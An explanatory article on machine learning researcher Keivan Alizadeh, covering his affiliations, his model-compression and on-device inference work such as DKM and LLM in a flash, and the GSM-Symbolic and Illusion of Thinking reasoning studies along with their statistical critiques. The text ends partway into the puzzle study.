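# Keivan Alizadeh: from efficient neural networks to Apple machine learning research

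## Alizadeh's career and collaborators

Keivan Alizadeh is a machine learning researcher, at Apple as of March 2026, whose papers mostly concern one practical problem: how to run a neural network on hardware that is too small or too slow for it. The best known of them is probably *LLM in a flash* (2023), a way to run a language model bigger than a device's working memory. Outside that specialty, people are more likely to meet the name in arguments about whether AI systems reason. Alizadeh is a co-author of two Apple papers, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) and *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), that reported failures by such systems on school mathematics and on logic puzzles. Critics and defenders of the technology have fought over both since they appeared. (Alizadeh was the first author of neither, which is easy to forget when the name comes up mainly in that argument.)

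A neural network turns an input into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the outputs improve, and they normally stay fixed afterward. Inference means running the trained model to get an answer. A large language model, or LLM, is a neural network that has learned to predict text, which it reads and writes in pieces called tokens. A token is often a short word or part of a longer one. An LLM typically has billions of weights and needs most or all of them for every token it writes, so inference takes a lot of computing resources, and companies usually run it on servers. An on-device model runs on the user's own phone or computer, where memory and battery are limited. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems for scoring and comparing models.

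Nearly everything public about Alizadeh's career comes from the author lists of papers. These lists are good evidence of names, institutions and dates, but poor evidence of most other biographical details, such as degrees, job titles and who did which part of the work.

### Sharif University, 2017

In the earliest paper under Alizadeh's name, *Recurrent Poisson Factorization for Temporal Recommendation*, Hosseini, Alizadeh and colleagues (2017) tried to predict what a customer or listener will want next and when. Five of the seven authors, including Alizadeh, list Sharif University of Technology in Tehran as their institution. The other two were at the Georgia Institute of Technology. One of them, Mehrdad Farajtabar, later became a regular co-author of Alizadeh's at Apple.

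This is very likely the same Keivan Alizadeh, since it would be quite a coincidence for two people of that name to write machine learning papers with the same colleague, Farajtabar. However, this is an inference rather than a connection stated in a source.

The method itself is worth a look, since it shows where this line of work began. The standard approach at the time, Poisson factorization, starts from counts: how often user $u$ played or bought item $p$. It treats each count as a draw from a Poisson distribution, the usual model for the number of independent events in a fixed period:

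$$r_{up} \sim \text{Poisson}(\theta_u^{\top}\beta_p)$$

Here $\theta_u$ is a short list of learned numbers describing the user's tastes, and $\beta_p$ is a corresponding list for the item. The expected count is high when both lists have large values in the same positions. The method is appealing because it works from behavior alone, without ratings.

The trouble is that a count throws away the timing. Hosseini and colleagues compare a case with three events on days 1, 10 and 25 of a month to a case with all three on day 20, and a count model cannot tell the two apart. So they replaced the single distribution with a Poisson process, which has a rate at every moment. In its simplest form, the rate at which user $u$ returns to item $p$ at time $t$ is

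$$\lambda_{up}(t) = \theta_u^{\top}\beta_p + \sum_{e} e^{-\omega(t-t_e)}$$

where the sum runs over the user's earlier encounters with that item, $t_e$ is the time of each, and $\omega$ sets how fast the effect wears off. The first part is standing taste. The second is the pull of recent experience. If $\omega$ were 0.1 per day, say, a song played ten days ago would add about 0.37 to the rate, and one played a moment ago would add 1. Since the rate now depends on $t$, the model can estimate a return time as well as a favorite item.

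The authors then built three variants. The first allows for differences between heavy and light users, and the second lets tastes change over time. The third adds the influence of friends, which fades through the decaying term, whereas in an earlier social model a friend's purchase permanently raised a user's rate. They fitted the models with variational inference, which replaces an intractable probability calculation with an approximation that a computer can optimize, and designed the method to scale to millions of interactions. They tested the models on synthetic data and two real datasets. They assembled one of the real datasets from six months of listening by more than 1,000 people, with over 450,000 user-song pairs. They reported better results than many of the leading methods.

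None of this concerns hardware with limited resources. If this is the same person, Alizadeh changed subjects when moving to Seattle.

### The University of Washington and Xnor.ai

By June 2019 Alizadeh was at the University of Washington, the only affiliation listed for Alizadeh in the first version of *Butterfly Transform* (Alizadeh, Farhadi and Rastegari, 2019). The paper proposed a more computationally efficient building block for image-recognition networks. It lists Ali Farhadi under the university, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, a Seattle research institute) and a company called Xnor.ai, and Mohammad Rastegari under the institute and the company.

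*Butterfly Transform* (Alizadeh vahid, Prabhu and colleagues, 2020), a revised version of the paper, appeared at CVPR, a major computer vision conference. It again lists Alizadeh's affiliation as the University of Washington, but uses a longer form of the surname. Anyone searching for Alizadeh's work may find other variants, including "Keivan Alizadeh-Vahid" in the publication list of a University of Washington lab, and "Alizadeh Vahid" and "Keivan A. Vahid" elsewhere. The lab's list also credits Alizadeh on a 2021 paper, *Are We Overfitting to Experimental Setups in Recognition?*, with Matthew Wallingford as first author and Farhadi as last. Alizadeh could have been a graduate student or a member of staff at the university, and neither version of the Butterfly paper mentions a degree.

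Many of Alizadeh's colleagues worked at Xnor.ai or with its founders, Farhadi and Rastegari, who started the company while at Ai2. Asked what inspired it, Farhadi told Xconomy, in *AI Without the Costly GPU Chips?*, that they were "sick and tired of students coming to us and asking for GPU servers". GPUs are expensive graphics chips that are fast at the arithmetic neural networks use. The company took its name from XNOR networks, a design the two had published with colleagues in 2016. On his personal web page, *Mohammad Rastegari*, Rastegari describes the design as a network that uses binary operations for fast inference on limited hardware. Each weight in such a network can take only two values, so it can be stored in a single bit, and simple bitwise logic operations such as XNOR replace most of the multiplication.

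By 2019 the company was putting this kind of efficient AI on cameras, cars, drones and wearables, according to *Ali Farhadi*, the University of Illinois' award profile of its former student. Apple bought the company in 2020. Ai2's *Ali Farhadi* and MIT Technology Review's *Ali Farhadi* both call it the first on-device deep learning startup, but their wording is nearly identical and presumably comes from one biography, so they count as a single source for that claim, and one favorable to Farhadi.

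No source establishes that Alizadeh worked at Xnor.ai or joined Apple when it bought the company, and patent records differ on whether he was an inventor of the butterfly method. Xnor.ai applied for a patent on the method on June 3, 2020. The application, *Butterfly Transform Layer* (Farhadi and Rastegari, 2020), refers to a provisional filing of June 4, 2019 that has the same title as the paper. The application names only the company's two founders as inventors, although Alizadeh is the paper's first author. Patent Leaderboard's *Keivan Alizadeh Vahid* lists a patent with the same name as the application, granted on September 3, 2024, under Apple, with Alizadeh, Farhadi and Rastegari as inventors.

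So the list of inventors grew at some point, which is decent evidence that Alizadeh contributed to the invention. It isn't evidence of who was paying Alizadeh in 2019, since a patent can name inventors who never worked for the company that files it.

### Apple

Alizadeh's first paper with an Apple address is *DKM*, from August 2021, which is about compressing networks by making many weights share a few values. Alizadeh therefore moved between the 2020 CVPR paper and that date, soon after the Xnor.ai deal. These dates are approximate, because a paper can come out months after the work is done and still carry an old address. Farhadi and Rastegari may have been the connection, but that is a guess based on the timing.

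Alizadeh's latest dated affiliation is with Apple, in a March 2026 paper. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* studies how models search long texts, and all four authors list Apple as their affiliation. Alizadeh and Parshin Shojaee are joint first authors who contributed equally, and Alizadeh is one of three corresponding authors. The paper gives no job titles, so "researcher" here describes the work, not a rank.

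### Collaborators

Farhadi is the most prominent of Alizadeh's collaborators from the Washington years, and worked with Alizadeh on the Butterfly Transform and the 2021 recognition paper. Farhadi became a professor at the university in 2012 and joined Ai2 in 2015 to lead its computer vision team. Farhadi then led what the Ai2 biography calls Apple's next-generation machine learning efforts until 2023, before returning to Ai2 as chief executive. Many biographies stop there and are now out of date. In August 2026, Foley (2026) interviewed Farhadi in *Microsoft 2.5*, as the leader of Microsoft's Superintelligence team, about building the company's own frontier models.

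Rastegari appears in both periods. A profile from the Embedded Vision Summit, an industry conference, lists Rastegari as chief technology officer of Xnor.ai and research scientist at Ai2 in 2019. After the sale, Rastegari worked with Alizadeh on *DKM* and *LLM in a flash*. In November 2024, Rastegari's own page listed a position as senior technical manager in Apple's AI organization and an affiliate position at the University of Washington. These may well have changed in the two years since.

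Minsik Cho was first author of *DKM*, the earliest paper to list Alizadeh at Apple. Cho also worked on *LLM in a flash* and on the 2026 study, which still gives Apple as the affiliation. Most of their joint work has been about making models more efficient, and the 2026 paper is something of a departure for both of them.

Farajtabar is Alizadeh's longest-standing collaborator, if the 2017 identification is right. At Apple, Farajtabar was the last author (usually the senior author in this field) of *LLM in a flash*, both reasoning papers and a paper from March 2026. The same small group worked on these papers, which helps explain how Alizadeh, a specialist in efficient inference, came to work on reasoning.

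Iman Mirzadeh also belongs to that group. Mirzadeh worked on *LLM in a flash*, was the first author of *GSM-Symbolic*, and shared first authorship of *The Illusion of Thinking* with Shojaee. Mirzadeh earned a PhD from Washington State University (not the University of Washington) on continual learning, the problem of training a network on new things without erasing what it learned before. On a personal site in December 2025, Mirzadeh gave the title of Senior ML Research Engineer at Apple and listed inference efficiency and reasoning as current interests. Alizadeh's Apple papers broadly cover the same topics.

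Shojaee worked on *The Illusion of Thinking* as an intern at Apple while a doctoral student at Virginia Tech. In the 2026 paper, Shojaee's only affiliation is Apple.

Samy Bengio is the senior figure on the two reasoning papers, and those are the joint work with Alizadeh that matters here. Bengio joined Apple in 2021 to lead AI research, after many years at Google, and was still at Apple when *The Illusion of Thinking* came out in June 2025. (Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning pioneer who often speaks about AI risk, is a brother, and readers sometimes confuse the two.)

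There are similar but less famous connections. For example, Maxwell Horton published on network compression with Farhadi and Rastegari in 2021, according to the University of Washington list, and co-authored *The Illusion of Thinking* in 2025.

### The lesser papers

Alizadeh is also an author of several lesser-known Apple papers. *Duo-LLM* (2024), with Alizadeh as first author, studies how much computation each token needs, using a model where a token can go through a large module, go through a small one, or skip the step. *Scaling Smart* (2024) starts training a large model from a smaller trained one by expanding the small model's weights in a way that preserves its outputs. *SALSA* (2024) concerns training from human preferences, where a penalty normally keeps the model close to a single reference model. It uses an average of two models' weights as the reference, so that training can explore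 further from its starting point.

Alizadeh is also one of the many contributors to Apple's 2024 technical report on the models behind Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features. The report describes an on-device model of about 3 billion weights and a larger one for servers. Another paper, at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, gives a mathematical account of loss of plasticity, in which a network that keeps training on changing data slowly loses its ability to learn. It traces the problem to units that freeze or become copies of one another, a state that ordinary training has trouble leaving.

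## Methods for making neural networks smaller and cheaper to run

A network may be impractical to run on a phone because it needs more arithmetic than the chip can do in time, or because its weights take up more space than the phone has. Alizadeh's main efficiency papers address these problems one at a time. Reducing one often does nothing for the other and sometimes makes it worse, so the drawbacks below matter as much as the reported improvements.

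### Butterfly Transform

An image-recognition network represents each position in an image as a list of numbers, one per channel. A channel corresponds roughly to a feature, such as an edge or a texture, and its number measures how strongly that feature appears at that position. Networks designed for phones, such as MobileNet, alternate between two operations. One blends neighboring positions within each channel separately, and the other mixes all the channels at each position. The second operation accounts for 95% of the computation in the first MobileNet, according to Alizadeh and colleagues.

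Mixing $n$ channels takes a lot of computation because each of the $n$ outputs is a weighted sum of all $n$ inputs. Each position therefore needs $n^2$ multiplications, or 262,144 for 512 channels.

The butterfly transform does the mixing in a series of cheap stages. First, split the list into two halves. Each new value is a weighted sum of just two old ones, one from the same place in each half, so the whole stage takes $2n$ multiplications. Then do the same within each half, then within each quarter, and so on. After one stage every value depends on two of the original inputs, after two stages on four, and after $\log_2 n$ stages on all of them. For 512 channels that means nine stages:

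$$2n\log_2 n = 2 \times 512 \times 9 = 9{,}216$$

This is about 28 times fewer multiplications. The pattern comes from the fast Fourier transform, the standard algorithm for breaking a signal into frequencies. Alizadeh and colleagues also proved that the growth rate is the best possible if every input must reach every output and no stage may have fewer than $n$ values. If each value in stage $i$ feeds $d_i$ values in the next, then one input can reach at most $d_1 \times d_2 \times \dots$ outputs, so this product must be at least $n$. The $d_i$ therefore add up to at least $\log_2 n$, and since each stage has at least $n$ values, the total number of connections is at least $n\log_2 n$.

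With 9,216 weights, a network can't express every mixture that it could with 262,144. The researchers therefore used the saved computation to add channels, and compared networks that needed about the same amount of computation. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photos in 1,000 categories, the largest gain for MobileNetV1 was about 6.75 percentage points, from 45.5% to 52.3% accuracy at just over 20 million operations per image. At 150 million operations the gain was only about 1 point, so the method helps mostly with very small networks.

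The paper did not show that fewer operations meant less running time. It left fast inference on small devices as a hypothesis for future implementations to test. A butterfly version of MobileNet with four times the channels matches the original's operation count but needs about four times the working memory, and the wider networks also took longer to train. During training, weight decay, a routine technique that nudges weights toward zero, can almost completely cut the connection between an input and an output, because the butterfly transform has only one path between them.

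Others were working on the same structure. In June 2019, Stanford DAWN's *Butterflies Are All You Need* described butterfly matrices that could learn fast versions of standard mathematical transforms and also compress neural networks. Alizadeh and colleagues adapted such a butterfly method to MobileNetV1 and got 49.7% accuracy, against 54.3% for their own method at the same operation count. They ran the comparison themselves and had to modify the rival method for the task, so the result is decent but not decisive evidence. The 2024 patent from Farhadi and Rastegari's application describes a butterfly layer placed right after the step that blends neighboring positions, but it isn't evidence that any Apple product uses one.

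### DKM and eDKM

Cho, Alizadeh-Vahid and colleagues (2021), in *DKM*, set out to cut storage, not arithmetic. The first two authors contributed equally.

A weight normally takes 32 bits. If a layer uses only four different values, a device can store those four in a small table and keep a 2-bit index for each weight, which makes the layer about 16 times smaller. Apple calls this palettization in its software. The usual way to choose the shared values, or centroids, is k-means clustering, which assigns each weight to the nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the average of its weights, and repeats both steps.

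K-means is weak here because it doesn't take the task into account. Training works by estimating how a tiny change in each number would affect the network's error, but an assignment can't change by a tiny amount because each weight belongs to one centroid or another. When a weight is almost midway between two centroids, the nearer one is only slightly closer, and the other might be better for the network.

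DKM makes the assignment gradual. Each weight $w_i$ divides its membership among all the centroids $c_j$, with larger shares for nearer ones:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{-|w_i-c_j|/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{-|w_i-c_k|/\tau}}$$

Each centroid then moves to the average of the weights, counted by their shares, and each weight takes on a blend of the centroids:

$$c_j = \frac{\sum_i a_{ij}w_i}{\sum_i a_{ij}}, \qquad \tilde{w}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}c_j$$

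Suppose the centroids are 0 and 1 and a weight is 0.45. With the temperature $\tau$ at 0.1, the weight belongs 73% to the first centroid and 27% to the second, so the network replaces the weight with their weighted average, 0.27. With $\tau$ at 0.01, it belongs almost entirely to the first. Language models use the same kind of formula in attention to calculate how much each earlier word should count.

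The computation repeats until the centroids settle, up to five rounds. The network then runs with the blended weights, and training sends corrections back through all of these steps, so the weights and centroids change together to reduce the error on the task. When training ends, each weight is set to its nearest centroid, which lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.7 points in the main ImageNet tests.

DKM can also cluster short groups of weights. In most of ResNet50, a standard image network, each group of six weights shared one 6-bit index into a table of 64 patterns, or one bit per weight. Compression shrank the network by a factor of 29.4, from 97.5 MB to 3.3 MB, and lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 74.5%. MobileNetV1, which was already compact, lost 7 points when compressed by a factor of 22.4.

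DKM's main limit is memory during training. It compares every weight with every centroid and keeps the results of each round, so memory use grows with the number of rounds and doubles with each extra bit. One ResNet50 setting ran out of memory even on two machines with eight data-center GPUs each. *IDKM* (Jaffe, Singh and Bullo, 2023) removed the dependence on the number of rounds and compressed a smaller network, ResNet18, on hardware where DKM could not train at all.

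The problem is far worse for language models. Cho, Alizadeh (listed as Vahid) and colleagues calculated in *eDKM* (2023) that the table of shares for LLaMA 7B, a model with 7 billion weights, would take at least 224 GB of memory with 16 centroids. Their main fix is to compute the shares only once for each distinct weight value. This saves memory because a 16-bit number can take only 65,536 different values, so billions of the weights must repeat. They also split the list of indexes across GPUs and avoided copying the same data twice. In a test on one attention layer, memory use fell from 1,600 MB to 12 MB, but the computation took 1.7 times as long.

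This let them compress LLaMA 7B from 12.6 GB to 2.5 GB, at about 3 bits per weight. The loss in accuracy varies widely by test. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, the score fell only from 79.3% to 77.7%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, it fell from 48.0% to 40.3%, and on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, from 35.2% to 30.3%. The much larger drop reported on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, from 76.1% to 54.6%, may not be real. In the same comparison, crude rounding to 4 bits scores 72.7% while two more careful 4-bit methods score about 55%, so the figures probably mix two ways of scoring.

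Apple offers developers DKM as an option in Core ML Tools, its package for preparing models to run on its devices. Apple's *Source code for coremltools.optimize.torch.palettization.palettizer* credits the DKM paper. *Palettization Algorithms*, part of the package's documentation, rates DKM as the most accurate of the available methods at a given size, but also the slowest and the one that needs the most data. In Apple's tests, ResNet50 was 75.5% accurate at 2 bits, compared with 76.1% uncompressed. MobileNetV3-small fell from 67.6% to 59.8%.

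That training may be unnecessary when less compression is needed. *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* (2026) applied ordinary k-means to Llama 3.1 8B with no retraining, using 8,192 shared values across all the clustered layers. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose only from 8.64 to 9.08.

### LLM in a flash

Even a compressed model may not fit in a device's DRAM, the small, fast memory that holds the data the processor is using. Flash memory, the slower storage that holds apps and photos, is at least ten times larger. In *LLM in a flash*, Alizadeh, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2023) asked whether a device could keep a model in flash and load only the weights it needs into DRAM as the model generates text.

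The main test model, OPT 6.7B, takes up 13.4 GB at 16 bits per weight. The Apple M1 Max laptop used in the experiments can read about 6.1 GB per second from flash, so reading the whole model would add 2.2 seconds to every token. The method therefore depends on finding weights that a given token doesn't need.

#### Where the zeros come from

Most of the skippable weights are in the feed-forward layers, which hold nearly two-thirds of OPT's weights. Each layer first multiplies its input by one set of weights to produce a long list of intermediate values, called neurons. It then applies an activation function to the neurons. The simplest is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and changes negative ones to zero. Finally, the layer multiplies the neurons by a second set of weights to produce the output. A neuron at zero adds nothing to the output, so computing it and multiplying it by its weights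 in the second set are both unnecessary for that token. The share of neurons that are exactly zero, called activation sparsity, is 97% in OPT 6.7B.

Many newer models had given up ReLU for smoother functions, such as GELU and SiLU, whose outputs are often close to zero but rarely equal to it. Falcon 7B had 1% sparsity and Llama 7B had none. In *ReLU Strikes Back*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023) argued that the smoother functions were not worth the lost sparsity. They trained a 1.3-billion-weight model from scratch several times, changing only the activation function, and accuracy hardly differed. They then put ReLU into existing models and trained them on another 30 billion tokens to recover accuracy. Sparsity rose to 94% in Falcon and 62% in Llama, and average accuracy on a set of tests fell by 1.6 and 1.3 points. Adding more ReLUs elsewhere in the network cut Falcon's computation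 to a third of the original and brought its total accuracy loss to 2 points.

The paper describes these losses as small and attributes them partly to the short retraining. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Llama's 62% sparsity was also well below OPT's. *LLM in a flash* instead used a Llama 2 model with another group's version of ReLU, which also sets small positive values to zero and reaches about 90% sparsity.

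#### Loading only what a token needs

Most neurons will be zero, but the program can skip loading their weights only if it identifies them first. Alizadeh and colleagues trained a small extra network for each layer that uses the output of the preceding attention step to predict which neurons will be zero. The attention weights, about a third of the model, stay in DRAM permanently. The predictors mark too many neurons as active, about three times the true number in OPT, because loading an inactive neuron only wastes time, while missing an active one changes the model's output. The active neurons they miss mostly have values close to zero.

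The second technique, windowing, works because a neuron that is active for one token is often active for the next few, as *ReLU Strikes Back* had already reported. The program keeps the neurons active for about the last five tokens in DRAM, loads only those that are missing, and drops those no longer in use. In OPT, this reduced the share of feed-forward neurons loaded per token from about 10% to 2.4%.

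Flash is also much slower at many small reads than at one long read, since every read begins with a delay. Each neuron needs a column of weights from the first step and a row from the second, always together, so storing the two side by side doubles the size of each read. Alizadeh and his colleagues also tried storing neurons next to the ones they most often fire with. This failed because nearly all neurons fired most often with the same few very active ones, so the program kept reloading those.

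These are the results for reading OPT 6.7B from flash on the M1 Max, with each row adding one technique:

| Setup | Kept in DRAM | Read per token | Read speed | Reading time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reload the whole model | 0 GB | 13.4 GB | 6.10 GB/s | 2,196 ms |
| Keep half in DRAM | 6.7 GB | 6.7 GB | 6.10 GB/s | 1,090 ms |
| Add predictors | 4.8 GB | 0.9 GB | 1.25 GB/s | 738 ms |
| Add windowing | 6.5 GB | 0.2 GB | 1.25 GB/s | 164 ms |
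| Add bundling | 6.5 GB | 0.2 GB | 2.25 GB/s | 87 ms |

The predictors cut the data read more than sevenfold, but reading time fell by only a third because scattered reads are slow. Windowing brought the largest further drop in reading time.

#### How much faster, and than what?

Including time for arithmetic and memory handling, Alizadeh and colleagues reported running OPT 4 to 5 times faster than naive loading on a CPU, a computer's general-purpose processor, and 20 to 25 times faster on a GPU. The abstract gives more cautious figures of "up to" 4 and 20 times. The time per token fell from 3,182 to 669 milliseconds on the laptop's CPU, and from 2,218 to 84 milliseconds on an NVIDIA graphics card.

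Naive loading is a weak baseline because it reads the entire model from flash for every token and keeps none of it in DRAM. The new method has DRAM for about half the model, and anyone with that much memory would at least keep half the weights there. "LLM in a Flash" includes this fairer "hybrid" comparison for some models on the CPU, where the speedup shrinks to a useful but more modest 2.8 times for Falcon 7B, 1.9 for Llama 2 7B and 1.3 for the smaller Phi-2. On the GPU, loading half of OPT from flash would take roughly 1,100 milliseconds per token, so the new method would still be about 13 times faster, which is impressive.

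When the ordinary dense model fits entirely in memory, its arithmetic takes only 22 milliseconds on the graphics card. Running from flash is about four times slower.

OPT lost little accuracy, with its HellaSwag score falling from 50.3% to 49.8%. Llama 2's MMLU score fell from 41.8% to 38.6%, but nearly all of that loss came from making the model sparse rather than from the predictors.

Battery life is a more serious problem for phones. The sparse model drew less power at any moment than a dense model of similar size, but it took longer, so it used more energy overall. The paper leaves detailed measurements of power and heat to future work. The tests handled one conversation at a time and ran on laptops, a desktop-class Mac chip and a Linux machine, not on a phone. For phones, the paper estimates that a 7-billion-weight model at 4 bits per weight would need less than 2 GB of DRAM instead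 of 3.5 GB, given specially written software.

### How on-device models fit in 2025 and 2026

The usual solution since then has been to make the whole model small enough for DRAM. Like Alizadeh's paper, *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026), a study of language models on Android phones, calculates that 7 billion weights at 16 bits need over 14 GB, which is more than most flagship phones can give to an app. The researchers therefore reduced every model to about 4 bits per weight. According to the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola can run models of up to about 4 billion weights (roughly 2 GB) in this form. The survey attributes this more to better small models than to better chips.

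Apple's on-device model of 2025 goes further. It has about 3 billion weights, and Apple (2025) describes training it to work at 2 bits per weight, which would bring the weights down from about 6 GB at 16 bits to about 0.75 GB. As in DKM, the network learns to live with coarse values during training instead of having them forced on it afterward. (The survey describes the compression as low-bit palettization, and not a uniform 2-bit scheme. That would make it a closer relative of DKM, though it wouldn't show that Apple used DKM itself.)

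Besides its weights, a language model has to keep a KV cache in memory while generating text. The cache stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to compute them again. In Apple's model, the last 37.5% of the layers reuse the cache from earlier layers instead of making their own. This cuts the cache's size by 37.5%, and the wait for the first token by about as much.

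Later research takes the idea of running models from flash further. *LLM in a flash* moves selected weights to the processor, whereas *LLM Inference in a Flash!* (2026) proposes doing the arithmetic inside the flash memory itself, which saves much of the energy needed to move the weights. Flash wears out with repeated writing, so it is poorly suited to storing a constantly changing KV cache. The researchers therefore compress the cache using a large dictionary that the device only has to read. Using a model of the hardware rather than a working phone, they estimate that one version of the design would cut delay by a factor of 3.1 and energy use by a factor of 2.7 for short texts, and by factors of 4.4 and 6.8 for long ones.

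## Tests of reasoning in GSM-Symbolic and The Illusion of Thinking

Alizadeh's two papers on reasoning barely concern memory or speed. The index ML Anthology lists Alizadeh second of six authors on *GSM-Symbolic* and third of six on *The Illusion of Thinking*. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) marks only its first two authors as equal contributors. Neither paper explains who did what, so this section treats the work as joint.

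### School math with the numbers changed

GSM8K is a benchmark of more than 8,000 school math problems that need only the four basic operations. By 2024 the best LLMs answered about 95% of its test questions correctly. But the questions had been public since 2021, and a model trained on a question may answer it correctly without working it out.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) checked for this by turning questions into templates. In one original question, Sophie has 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 rings for her nephew, then buys a tube of balls that brings the total to 62 toys. The question asks how many balls were in the tube, and the answer is 14. The template has blanks for the name, the relative and the numbers, a range of values for each blank, and a condition that the parts add up to the total. A program can fill in the blanks any number of times and calculate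 the new answer each time. The researchers wrote 100 templates, generated 50 variants of each, and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions. Every prompt began with eight solved examples.

GSM-Symbolic grouped the questions into 50 tests, each with one variant of every template. Gemma2-9B, a small open model, scored over 12 percentage points higher on its best test than on its worst, and the gap for Phi-3.5-mini was about 15 points. Most models also had lower average scores on the variants than on the 100 original questions. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers.

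The researchers then made the questions longer. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. An extra clause drops the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which lowers the bill to $24. Another clause takes 25% off any bill over $10, which lowers the bill to $18.

The last experiment in GSM-Symbolic added a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Both Llama3-8B and OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five and answered 185.

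These are the average scores of four of the models, in percent:

| Model | 100 originals | Variants | One extra clause | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The small models did much worse on longer questions, but performance hardly changed for o1-preview, an early reasoning model (an LLM trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers). The irrelevant remark lowered the scores of all the models, and showing them solved examples of the same question without the remark mostly didn't help.

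Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that the LLMs of the time could not do genuine logical reasoning and instead imitated reasoning steps from their training data. Many readers took this as settled. According to The Decoder's *Apple AI researchers question OpenAI's claims about o1's reasoning capabilities*, the AI researcher François Chollet called the study "one more piece of evidence to add to the pile" and said it was becoming conventional wisdom that LLMs can't do logic.

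### How much of the drop is real

The spread of scores is weak evidence. A model that gets 79% of such questions right in the long run won't get exactly 79 right in every set of 100. If the questions are independent, the standard deviation of its score is

$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.79 \times 0.21} \approx 4.1$$

so a gap of 12 between the best and worst of 50 tests is unremarkable. The standard deviation of Gemma2-9b-it's scores was actually smaller, about 3.0.

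Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, made this point and then tested the drop in averages. For 21 of the 25 models, they found no statistically significant difference between the originals and the variants. Three models did worse on the variants and one did better. (Two of those four results are suspect, because the Apple paper's score table gives Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b exactly the same averages on the variants as their instruction-tuned versions, although their scores on the originals are far apart. This looks like a copying error.) When they tested groups of seven fairly independent models together, they found some evidence of a small but real decline.

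Larger numbers, rather than a failure to reason, could also explain a decline in scores. In the original question about Sophie's toys, the total was 62 and the answer was 14. The template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that arithmetic slips caused by this change would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score on that question by about 4.5 points. The model's overall drop was 5.9 points. For Llama3-8B, the estimated reduction was under 1 point. Both estimates come from a single template.

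In a revised version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues conceded that their results are not significant under Ivanova's assumptions, but they rejected the assumptions. They argued that someone who understands a problem should solve it every time after a change of names, so there should be almost no variation. This is a fair argument about names, since a new name makes the arithmetic no harder, and Gemma2-9B did miss some renamed versions of questions it had answered correctly. That shows the model is not an ideal reasoner, but it doesn't prove the more interesting claim that the model isn't reasoning at all.

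GSM-Symbolic makes a better case with the longer questions. It reports that 97.1% of the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's answers were correct even when the questions had two extra clauses. At that rate, the model would get ten equations in a row right about 75% of the time, but it scored 41.8%, so arithmetic slips can't account for most of its wrong answers.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models with a statistical method that accounts for some templates being harder than others. All 20 are small and now old. Eight showed a significant change between originals and variants, before any correction for the number of models tested. The team also confirmed that the variants contain larger numbers, contrary to what the Apple researchers had written, and for four of the eight the effect was no longer significant once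 they controlled for this. Among the remaining models, Phi-2's drop disappeared when it could write code to do the calculation, and Gemma-2b's disappeared when the solved examples listed the known quantities first. Only Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral seemed to fit the pattern-matching explanation.

These criticisms don't apply to the test with irrelevant remarks, where Ivanova and colleagues found a significant drop for every model. The doubt about that test concerns its questions. Apple never released the dataset, so a rerun described in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, used new remarks written by Claude Opus 4.6 in the same style. GPT-4o and two newer Claude models showed nearly the same drop as in 2024. But many of the remarks were ambiguous, such as one giving a second price for the same item. On the 117 of 945 that another model, GPT-5.5, classified as truly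 irrelevant, scores fell by 0 to 2 points, a drop indistinguishable from zero.

Since GPT-4o was in both studies, better models can't be the whole explanation. One weakness of the filter is that a model picked the clearly irrelevant remarks, and those may be the ones that models easily ignore. A second model applying the same test kept 36% of the remarks instead of 12%, but the drop disappeared there too. The kiwi answer is still wrong, but we don't know how many of Apple's unpublished questions were as clear as the kiwi question.

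### Puzzles that get harder one piece at a time

By 2025 the leading companies were selling reasoning models, and the same Apple group wanted to know what the extra steps bought. Shojaee and colleagues used puzzles because they could increase the difficulty gradually and have a program check every move:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves.
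- In Checker Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding or jumping, which takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves.
- In River Crossing, $n$ actors and their $n$ agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is there.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

"The Illusion of Thinking" mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. The researchers ran each model 25 times on each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens.

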